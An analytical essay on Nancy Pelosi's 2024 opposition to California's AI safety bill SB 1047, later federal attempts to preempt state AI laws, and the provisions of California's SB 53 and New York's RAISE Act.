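# Nancy Pelosi's 2024 argument for congressional leadership on AI rules, in hindsight

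## What Pelosi said about California's AI safety bill in August 2024

On 16 August 2024, Nancy Pelosi came out against SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on the companies building the most powerful AI models. Pelosi, a Democrat, had been Speaker of the US House of Representatives from 2007 to 2011 and from 2019 to 2023, and she still represented San Francisco in Congress. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, is also a San Francisco Democrat. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

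Pelosi's statement opened with the work that President Biden and Congress were doing on AI, but she did not go so far as to argue that Washington should write the rules and Sacramento should keep out. Other opponents of the bill did, and her opening makes it easy to remember her statement as the same argument. How well the 2024 argument has held up depends a good deal on whose argument it is.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws often define these models by the computing power used to train them, because a developer can measure that before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Congress can preempt state law with a floor, which sets a minimum and lets states go further, or a ceiling, which forbids them from going further. If Congress required developers to report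 serious safety incidents within 72 hours, California could still require a report within 24 hours under a floor, but not under a ceiling. A politician can therefore want Congress to act on AI without wanting to stop the states from acting too.

### What SB 1047 required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these (training it further), if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Wiener's office described the covered models as substantially more powerful than any that then existed, according to *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, a San Francisco Chronicle report reprinted by Government Technology. A startup with a few million dollars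 to spend on computing would have had no duties as a developer.

The bill targeted "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other comparably serious harms. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

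Before training a covered model, a developer would have to secure it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down completely, adopt a written safety protocol, and publish a redacted copy of that protocol. Before release, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year. Developers would have 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state attorney general.

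Accounts of the attorney general's powers differed at the time. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'* reported that the state could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. This overstated the change, because under the final text the attorney general could still sue over any violation. The text did restrict the main fine on developers, which required a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk to public safety. The fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For any covered model trained from scratch, the maximum fine for a first violation was therefore at least $10 million. A court could also order a developer to stop, even if no harm had occurred.

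The restriction on fines was new, part of a package of amendments that Wiener accepted on 15 August, the day before Pelosi's statement. Many of the amendments came from the AI developer Anthropic. Calvin listed them for one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Wiener also removed the threat of perjury charges, dropped a planned state agency for frontier models, and replaced a duty of "reasonable assurance" with one of "reasonable care", the more familiar standard in American liability law. Pelosi did not discuss any of these changes in her statement.

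### The statement of 16 August

*Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* (Pelosi, 2024) opens with federal work on AI. Pelosi wrote that Biden had taken the lead, and that both chambers of Congress had early on called in academics, entrepreneurs and leaders from the public, private and non-profit sectors. Any federal-first reading has to rest on her next sentence, which describes the review as "coming down to if and what standards and guardrails should Congress legislate". By writing "if", she acknowledged that Congress had not yet decided whether to set standards at all. She added that the work was continuing in the House's Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, which had not yet reported. Its co-chairs, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, were both from California.

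Pelosi then turned to the bill, saying that "many of us in Congress" viewed SB 1047 as "well-intentioned but ill informed". She pointed to Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, who had sent Wiener her objections, and to Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, who had joined other House members in a letter to Newsom. Pelosi wanted California to lead in AI while protecting consumers, data and intellectual property, and she judged the bill "more harmful than helpful in that pursuit". She named no clause that she would change, so her case against the bill's design rests entirely on the arguments of the people she cited.

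Lofgren's objection was the most detailed. In a letter of 7 August, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she argued that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations the bill relied on were badly underdeveloped, and that it focused on hypothetical catastrophes while ignoring misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. She also feared that developers would stop releasing open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, if they were held responsible for other people's misuse, and that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that somebody else could switch off. She supported the bill's protection of whistleblowers and CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster, and asked Wiener to put the rest aside for further study. She did not argue in the letter that the subject belonged to Congress. Khanna's objection was similar. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE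 (2024), he agreed "wholeheartedly that there is a need for legislation", but thought that the bill as written would be ineffective and would punish individual entrepreneurs and small businesses.

Pelosi referred her readers to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, for "a better path". Ten days earlier, Li had warned in Fortune that SB 1047 would stifle innovation and harm the American AI ecosystem. Pelosi then noted that the California legislature had many other AI proposals before it. Near the end, she called for legislation that is "a model for the nation and the world", as reported in Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024).

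In the statement, Pelosi neither asks for preemption nor tells states to wait. It opens with two paragraphs on federal work, which would be odd if that work had no bearing on the bill, so a reader can infer that a state legislature should hold back while Congress deliberates. But the ending suggests otherwise. The call for a model law comes straight after the remark about other California bills, so it reads most naturally as a call on California. Pelosi's next public criticism also suggests that she objected to this bill rather than to state legislation in general. On KQED's radio programme Forum on 29 August, she told listeners that California had "the responsibility to do the right thing" and should not pass a bill that failed to do the job.

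Pelosi was also rumoured to have an electoral motive. Politico had reported that Wiener might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi replied on the same programme that her opposition had "nothing to do with elections". The rumour has no bearing on whether her criticisms were right.

### The opponents who wanted federal rules

The letter Pelosi referred to went to Newsom on 15 August from eight California Democrats in the House: Lofgren, Eshoo, Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They asked him to veto the bill if it reached him, and conceded that it was "somewhat unusual" for members of Congress to comment on state legislation. The passages in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) and in the Chronicle report mostly repeat Lofgren's earlier points. The members wrote that the methods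 for understanding and reducing AI risk were "still in their infancy", and that the bill created "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit". They do not tell California in any of those passages to leave the subject to Congress, though people sometimes cite the letter as the federal argument. The letter did recommend federal rules once, for the physical tools needed to make a weapon of mass destruction.

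Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) made the federal argument itself in a letter to Robert Rivas, the speaker of the State Assembly. They wrote that on some subjects, including those of SB 1047, "state legislative bodies should defer to the federal legislative efforts". They argued that if California restricted the open release of a model, somebody could release it in another state and Californians would download it anyway. They also argued that AI crosses national borders and only the federal government can negotiate with other countries, and that Congress had to weigh innovation and the American lead over China as well as safety as it worked out its own scheme. The two members recalled that they had fought to protect California's privacy laws and its special powers under the Clean Air Act from federal preemption, so they were not against state law in general. Pelosi had taken a similar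 stand on privacy in 2022.

OpenAI (2024), the maker of ChatGPT, went further in its letter to Wiener of 21 August. It wrote that frontier regulation should be "shaped and implemented at the federal level", and warned against "a patchwork of state laws", the critics' term for differing state laws that a company must obey all at once. Its main argument was national security. It said that expertise on biological and nuclear weapons sits in federal agencies, and that states competing with them for scarce specialists would weaken everyone. It added that the question of open versus closed models is tied to export controls and investment rules, which are federal responsibilities. OpenAI left to the states issues such as bias in hiring, deepfakes, and the building of data centres and power plants.

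To show that Congress was active, OpenAI's letter named three bills the company supported. OpenAI described one as giving congressional backing to the new US AI Safety Institute, another as widening access to computing for research, and the third as funding AI education. It did not describe any of them as putting a duty on OpenAI. The company also cited Pelosi and the California delegation's warning that SB 1047 would stifle innovation. In the next paragraph, it concluded that the country needed federal policies "rather than state ones", so a quick reader could easily credit her with that conclusion too.

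On the day of the veto, Lofgren restated her view in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI* (2024). She called AI risk an issue that "should be handled at the federal level" and said Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance".

### The replies

Wiener wrote in answer to OpenAI, "I agree that ideally Congress would handle this", but added that Congress had not done so and that he doubted it would, as quoted in PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. He had earlier remarked that, apart from the law against TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology regulation "since computers used floppy disks". He also noted that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill. He called the threat that companies would leave the state a "tired argument",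 according to Fortune (2024), and answered that the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based. He replied to Pelosi that every large AI laboratory had already promised to run the safety tests that the bill required, as The Voice of San Francisco reported.

Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 1047, gave the sharpest reply to Pelosi and the eight members. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi was surprised that members of Congress, "mired in gridlock on federal AI regulation", would try to obstruct a state. Gandhi argued that if they thought state rules were inappropriate, they could write a federal law on the same risks and preempt California's. One section of the bill already provided that it would not apply where federal law preempted it. Gandhi also listed measures Congress had failed to pass over the years, including a comprehensive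 privacy law, protections against the harms of social media, and net neutrality.

This is a good answer to Lofgren and OpenAI, but only a partial one to Pelosi, who had not claimed that state action was improper. Gandhi's point-by-point defence of the bill answers her better, and parts of it hold up well against the final text. Lofgren had complained that developers would have to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that did not yet exist, but the final text required them only to "consider" such guidance. The shutdown duty applied only to models still in the developer's control, which removes most of the worry about a kill switch for products built on open models. The worry about liability for open models is harder to dismiss. A developer still had to take reasonable care that modified copies of its model did not cause critical harm, unless someone else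 had spent enough on retraining to become the responsible developer. It is hard to know how much care a court would have demanded from a company that had already put its model on the internet.

### Four claims, and the veto

The opponents of SB 1047 made at least four separate claims, and later events bear on each of them differently.

1. Congress was on its way to setting standards for AI. Pelosi made a weak version of this claim, that Congress was at work and had still to settle whether to legislate. Lofgren and OpenAI expressed more confidence.
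2. Federal rules for frontier models are better than state rules. Lofgren, Eshoo and OpenAI argued this outright. It is not in Pelosi's statement.
3. SB 1047 was badly designed. This was Pelosi's main point, though she took the reasons from others.
4. California should produce a model law. This one is Pelosi's own, and it sits awkwardly with the second.

The Senate voted 29 to 9 to send the bill to Newsom (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). He vetoed it a month later. There is no good evidence that Pelosi caused the veto. Roll Call listed members of Congress, along with Google and Mozilla, in an eclectic mix of critics who had urged the governor to act, and Newsom's message does not mention her. On the day of the veto, the Office of the Governor of California (2024) announced that Fei-Fei Li, whom Pelosi had pointed her readers to,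 would help lead the state's work on AI guardrails, which later produced a report. Soon afterwards, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to Pelosi and other members of the delegation who had opposed the bill, asking them to take the lead on a national law (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to the bill's design because it picked out models by size and cost, when smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and did not consider whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting. This is the third claim, made on somewhat different grounds from Lofgren's. He did not accept the second claim, and wrote "I disagree" in response to those who thought California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI. A California-only approach "may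 well be warranted", he wrote, "especially absent federal action by Congress", but it had to be based on empirical evidence and science. He did not ask the state to wait for Congress, and he agreed with Wiener that it could not wait for a catastrophe.

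## Federal attempts to override state technology laws, and Pelosi's record on them

Two years before SB 1047, Pelosi sided with California's privacy law over a federal bill. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have been the country's first comprehensive privacy law, and it would have preempted much of the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, which the state's voters had strengthened in 2020. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 53 to 2 in July 2022. As Speaker, Pelosi decided whether the full House would vote on it.

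Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, California Democrats who later signed the letter against SB 1047, cast the two votes against the bill. Eshoo had tried to change it to let states set stricter rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California’s tougher protections* (2022), the committee's chairman, Frank Pallone, refused because the change would have upset a compromise with Republicans, who wanted the federal law to override state laws.

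In a statement released on 1 September (Office of Speaker Nancy Pelosi, 2022), Pelosi objected that the bill did not guarantee "the same essential consumer protections" as California's laws (quoted in Duball, *Pelosi opposes proposed American Data Privacy and Protection Act*). She wanted California to go on enforcing those laws, and added that "states must be allowed to address rapid changes in technology". With that last remark, she was also asking for room for states to pass new laws. She praised the committee's work and promised to look for a solution with Pallone, and she was not against a federal privacy law as such.

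Many privacy advocates disagreed with Pelosi and thought the federal bill was stronger than California's law. Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?* cited a chart by three advocacy groups that rated the federal bill stronger on 14 of 25 points, roughly equal on nine and weaker on two. California relied mostly on consumers opting out of the sale of their data, whereas the federal bill would have limited what companies could collect. The bill would also have given people a much broader right to sue and let California's privacy agency enforce the federal rules. Brookings conceded that California's law might adapt better to new technology, because the state agency had broad power to write regulations. Pelosi's argument about rapid change was therefore sounder than her argument about existing protections. The essay *Nancy Pelosi Is Blocking Landmark Data Privacy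 Legislation* defended her on similar grounds, arguing that preemption would have stopped California from passing stronger laws later.

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argued in an ITIF statement that "no single state should stand in the way" of protections for all Americans. He said a patchwork of state privacy laws would cost more than $1 trillion over ten years. The week before, EPIC (2022), a privacy group, had joined nearly 50 others in urging Pelosi to hold a vote. They feared that failure would set the cause back by years.

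The House never voted on the privacy bill, which lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, was also dissatisfied with the text, so Pelosi was not the only obstacle. But Pelosi had helped to stop the bill, and in 2024 Encode Justice listed the lack of a privacy law among Congress's failures.

### The ten-year moratorium

The 2022 bill would have replaced state rules with federal ones. In May 2025, however, House Republicans proposed suspending state AI laws for ten years without writing any federal ones. They put the moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill that the Senate could pass by a simple majority through reconciliation.

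The House text barred states and local governments from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". States could still have passed such laws, but Cantwell pointed out in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that they would have had little reason to. Cantwell was by then the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee and opposed the moratorium, so her summary takes a broad view of its reach. She listed Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, California's rules on disclosing training data, the right to opt out of automated profiling in 17 states, victims' right to sue over sexually explicit deepfakes, and the rules that states set for their own purchases of AI. LAist reported that in California alone, the moratorium would have stopped the enforcement of more than 20 laws signed the year before and threatened another 30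 bills.

The ban let states keep laws that mainly removed barriers to AI, and general laws that treated AI like any comparable system. Shortly before the vote, Republicans also exempted laws carrying criminal penalties and limited the ban to AI "entered into interstate commerce", according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The House passed the whole budget bill on 22 May by 215 to 214.

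Supporters of the moratorium relied on the patchwork argument that OpenAI had used against SB 1047. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, made the other half of the 2024 case, that regulating AI was the job of Congress, as IVN's *California lawmakers push back* reported. He presented the moratorium as a way to hold off the states until a federal framework followed. Obernolte had co-chaired the House task force that Pelosi cited in her statement on SB 1047. But the text did not require Congress to produce a framework, and the moratorium would have lasted ten years whether it did or not. AI companies would also have lost a reason to bargain over federal rules, since they would already have been free of most state ones.

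The lack of a federal framework was central to California Democrats' reply. In a 5 June letter to Senate leaders, published in the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui's *Matsui Leads CA Colleagues in Opposing AI Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* (2025), they objected to blocking state laws "particularly without any meaningful federal alternative". They argued that "automated decision systems" could cover almost any computer processing, and that the exception for criminal penalties would push states to create crimes where a fine or lawsuit would be enough. They also noted that Obernolte's own task force had acknowledged the risks of a moratorium and recommended a study of existing state and federal law instead. The members argued that Congress had learned from years of state experiments how to write its recent law making it a crime to share intimate images without consent.

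The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions with no real bearing on the budget out of reconciliation bills, so Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, redesigned the moratorium as a condition of federal funding. States that wanted money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme would have to stop enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Senate Republicans renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", and the Senate parliamentarian ruled that it could stay in the bill, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Federal Temporary Pause of State AI Laws Clears Procedural Hurdle* (2025). In a second letter, included in the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui's *Matsui, McClain Delaney, Landsman, Carter Urge Senate Leadership to Strike Provision* (2025), House Democrats protested that the programme had already committed all of its $42.45 billion to states and territories.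 They feared that the administration could now claw back money from any state that kept its AI laws.

At the end of June, Cruz agreed to a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. They cut the pause to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on people's likenesses, provided those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics said this condition could nullify the exemptions. Blackburn withdrew her support within about a day and joined Cantwell in moving to strike the whole provision. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

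Opponents of preemption have cited that vote ever since, but it exaggerates their strength. Cruz himself voted to strike the moratorium because the compromise had collapsed and the provision was going to lose. The vote is evidence that the Senate would not pass this moratorium in this bill, not that 99 senators wanted to leave AI to the states.

### The defence bill and the executive order

The idea returned within five months. MeriTalk reported that in November 2025 House Majority Leader Steve Scalise was considering adding a moratorium to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. President Trump publicly called for federal action against state AI laws a day after the plan became known, according to the Center for American Progress. This attempt also failed when congressional leaders left the provision out of the defence bill, as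 the Office of Senator Mike Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* recounts.

Trump then acted alone. On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, whose text is in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president cannot repeal a state law by decree, so the order worked by giving federal agencies instructions and deadlines:

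- The attorney general was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. It was also to make states with such laws ineligible for BEAD money not needed for building networks, as far as federal law allowed.
- Other departments were to consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants.
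- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.
- The president's advisers were to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws.

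The order's only protection for state laws on child safety, data centres and a state's own use of AI was an instruction to the advisers not to propose preempting them. It did not place the same limit on the litigation task force.

The order had produced fairly little by the summer of 2026. The Commerce Department's list was due on 11 March but had still not appeared in late April, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) asked to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, the one state law that Trump had singled out in the order. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended disparities between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase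 diversity. Jenner & Block noted that the department's complaint did not mention the law's possible effects on other states. A victory on equal protection grounds would therefore have done little to show whether California's frontier safety law was secure.

In mid-June the Associated Press found no sign that the White House had carried out its threats to sue a state or withhold money (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). The administration had joined someone else's lawsuit in the Colorado case, so this finding holds only if joining a lawsuit does not count as suing. State legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than the year before. By July Colorado had repealed its law, but federal officials still used it as their example in a new proposal against state AI laws (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

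The Justice Department took xAI's side again in August, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images of people. It filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's view without making the government a party, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The filing appeared to conflict with the White House's earlier promise not to target state laws that protect consumers and children. In November the department announced another AI task force. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes its job as coordinating criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, which is different from suing states over their laws.

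### What Pelosi signed, and whether she changed her mind

On 26 November 2025, when the defence bill was still open and the executive order was only a rumour, Pelosi and 80 other House Democrats signed a letter to the leaders of both chambers, published by the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025). They opposed a moratorium in the defence bill and a presidential order with the same aim. They called SB 53, the transparency law for frontier developers that California had passed that autumn, "a common-sense framework". They wrote that Washington "has yet to enact, or even seriously discuss" a single comprehensive law on AI safety or accountability. They offered to work on federal legislation and liked that SB 53 could be aligned with a future federal standard.

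Ro Khanna and Ami Bera, who had both asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, also signed. So did Ted Lieu, which put him on the opposite side from Obernolte, his former co-chair. Zoe Lofgren did not sign. That proves little, but she had told California's legislators to defer to Congress, so if she had signed, she would have had more to explain than Pelosi did.

A letter like this is weaker evidence of what Pelosi thinks than a statement of her own, but she does not seem to have made a personal statement about the moratorium or the executive order in 2025 or 2026. Matsui led the letter, and a member who signs a colleague's letter endorses its main request but not necessarily every sentence. Matsui's office announced the California letter of 5 June without naming any other signatory, so it is unclear whether Pelosi signed that one. She is not among the signatories of a further letter on the defence bill,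 listed by the Office of Rep. Yvette D. Clarke (2025). She is also not among the original sponsors of a 2026 bill to repeal the executive order, although Khanna and Barragán are, according to the Office of Rep. Don Beyer's *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation*.

One reading of her record is that she changed her mind. In August 2024 she responded to California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, by describing the work of Congress, and 15 months later she defended California's right to legislate because Congress had done nothing. Another reading is that she had objected only to one badly made bill, not to state legislation in general. SB 53 was narrower than SB 1047, so she could accept it without contradicting her earlier opposition.

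The privacy fight makes the second reading much more likely. Pelosi's 2022 statement was her own, and she backed it with her power over the House's agenda, even though this annoyed her party's committee chairman and dozens of advocacy groups. The fight also counts against the more cynical explanation that she defended the states in 2025 only because Trump was attacking them. In 2022 she refused to let a bill override California's law even though a Democrat had written it and a Democrat was president. She was protecting an existing law that year, which is easier than welcoming a new one, but she also asked that states stay free to respond to new technology, and she ended her 2024 statement by calling for a model law.

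Pelosi's account of Congress changed. In 2025 she signed a letter denying that Washington had even seriously discussed a comprehensive law, which is hard to reconcile with the review she had pointed to in 2024. She may have signed without weighing that phrase, or she may have decided that the review had achieved nothing. Either way, her position on the states seems much the same in 2025 as in 2022.

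## SB 53, the safety law California passed in 2025

After his veto, Newsom asked three people to lead a study of how California should govern frontier AI. One was Fei-Fei Li, whom Pelosi had told her readers to look to for "a better path". The others were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's Supreme Court, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Their group published its final report in June 2025. Wiener's office then changed his new bill, SB 53, to match the report's recommendations more closely, according to Tech Policy Press. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

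### The expert report

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any bill. They agreed with Zoe Lofgren that the methods for testing AI models were immature. Lofgren had therefore wanted California to put most of SB 1047 aside for further study, but Bommasani, Singer and colleagues wanted companies to disclose more, because outsiders could not study the risks properly without the information. They cited an index on which major developers averaged 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks.

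They also argued, against those who had dismissed the risks as hypothetical, that lawmakers need not wait for a harm to occur, just as nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. They found that the evidence on chemical, biological and nuclear risks had grown in the three months since their draft. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI had warned that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Experts still disagreed about the danger, and some thought that harm on such a scale was decades away.

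The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Companies would publish how they test and secure their models, and outsiders would check their claims. The group favoured legal protection for independent researchers who look for flaws in models, and suggested that whistleblower protection might cover dangerous conduct that breaks no law. Developers would have to report harmful incidents, and users could choose to. The list of reportable incidents would start narrow and change with experience.

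The California Report on Frontier AI Policy said California could protect its residents, align its rules with those of other states, and leave room for federal action offering "a comparable degree of protection". Li had opposed SB 1047, but the report she helped to lead accepted that the state had a role in regulating AI.

SB 53 adopted the published safety practices, the whistleblower protection and the mix of compulsory and voluntary incident reports, but left out the protection for outside researchers. It also set a threshold based on company revenue, although the experts had advised against such generic thresholds because small firms can build powerful models.

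In July, the bill still required independent audits every year from 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that month that the delay would give the young auditing industry time to grow. The committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that Wiener removed the audit requirement in early September to meet opponents' objections. The September amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed several categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

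### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

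The law's main requirement is that each large developer publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model may pose a catastrophic risk, what it does in response, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. Companies choose their own danger thresholds and safeguards, but a company that doesn't follow its published framework breaks the law. A company may change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change.

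SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

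Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. A smaller developer's report needs little more than a product description with contact details, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Normally every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use of their models.

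Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public may also report incidents.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties. The penalties apply only to large developers and reach $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest of those companies.

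### What SB 53 dropped from SB 1047

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models and companies | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Had to meet a duty of reasonable care | Company chooses its own measures and must follow them |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
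| Release | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | Allowed, with a transparency report |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None; company discloses its use of outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, for incidents that raised the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, mostly for incidents that have caused harm |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
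| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees who manage the relevant risks |
| Changes to coverage | State agency sets new computing thresholds, with a board's approval | Department of Technology advises the legislature |

SB 53 also has no equivalent of the checks that SB 1047 would have imposed on operators of large computing clusters, but it keeps the plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster.

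SB 53 is easier to enforce in one respect, because a company can owe a fine for failing to publish a document, whereas SB 1047's main fine required a violation that caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The bigger change is that the company, rather than a court, now judges whether a model is safe enough to release. A court could have found under SB 1047 that a company had taken too little care, but under SB 53 the attorney general can hold a company to its own framework, which may be weak. This addresses much of the 2024 complaint that California was writing technical standards before the science was ready, but it leaves the law without a standard of its own.

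### Room for federal rules

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the same would have been true of SB 1047. Even without preemption, the Office of Emergency Services may recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then choose to follow the federal rules, and need not also report to California unless those rules require it. If it breaks the federal rules, it also violates SB 53. This option covers only incident reporting, so the developer would still have to meet California's requirements for a framework and transparency reports.

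Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, went further, writing that if Congress adopted national standards that matched or exceeded the law's protections, California would need to align its rules so that businesses did not face duplicate or conflicting duties. He asked the legislature to watch for such standards while keeping the "high bar established by SB 53". He gave no sign that he would accept a weaker federal law in exchange for uniformity.

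*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) called the law "a model for the nation to follow". Pelosi had asked for almost exactly such a model in August 2024, and two months after Newsom signed SB 53, she signed a letter praising it. In the governor's announcement, Li, Cuéllar and Chayes said the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report, so they were approving its direction more than every clause.

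### Supporters and opponents

Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support SB 53, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). In its letter to the legislature, Anthropic said it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state laws, but wrote that "powerful AI advancements won’t wait for consensus in Washington". It argued that the bill would mostly write into law what the leading companies already did, and would stop them from cutting back on safety disclosures to compete.

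OpenAI was more guarded. A spokesperson told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the law, "if implemented correctly", was a path towards harmonisation with the federal government, which the company considered the most effective approach. Meta called the law "a positive step" (Times of San Diego, 2025). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had subpoenaed his private communications about SB 53 and was using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics.

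Several trade groups opposed the bill, either outright or unless Wiener amended it. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected that a $1 million fine for a paperwork error was excessive, that 15 days might be too short to establish the facts, and that hackers might steal the risk summaries held by the state. Quoting the expert report, they also objected that the revenue threshold exempted small developers of dangerous models. That criticism is reasonable, though odd from groups that also wanted lighter duties. In the parts of the letter that the Assembly committee quotes, they did not argue that the subject belonged to Congress.

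The Trump administration and leading Republicans objected to state AI rules as such, and SB 53 did nothing to change that.

### New York and the patchwork

The warning about a patchwork is easiest to test on New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which the state legislature passed in June 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found that the version that first passed had similar definitions of risks and incidents to SB 53, and the same basic duties to write a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report incidents. New York gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gave them 15 days. New York's fines were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. California required a transparency report for each released model, which New York did not.

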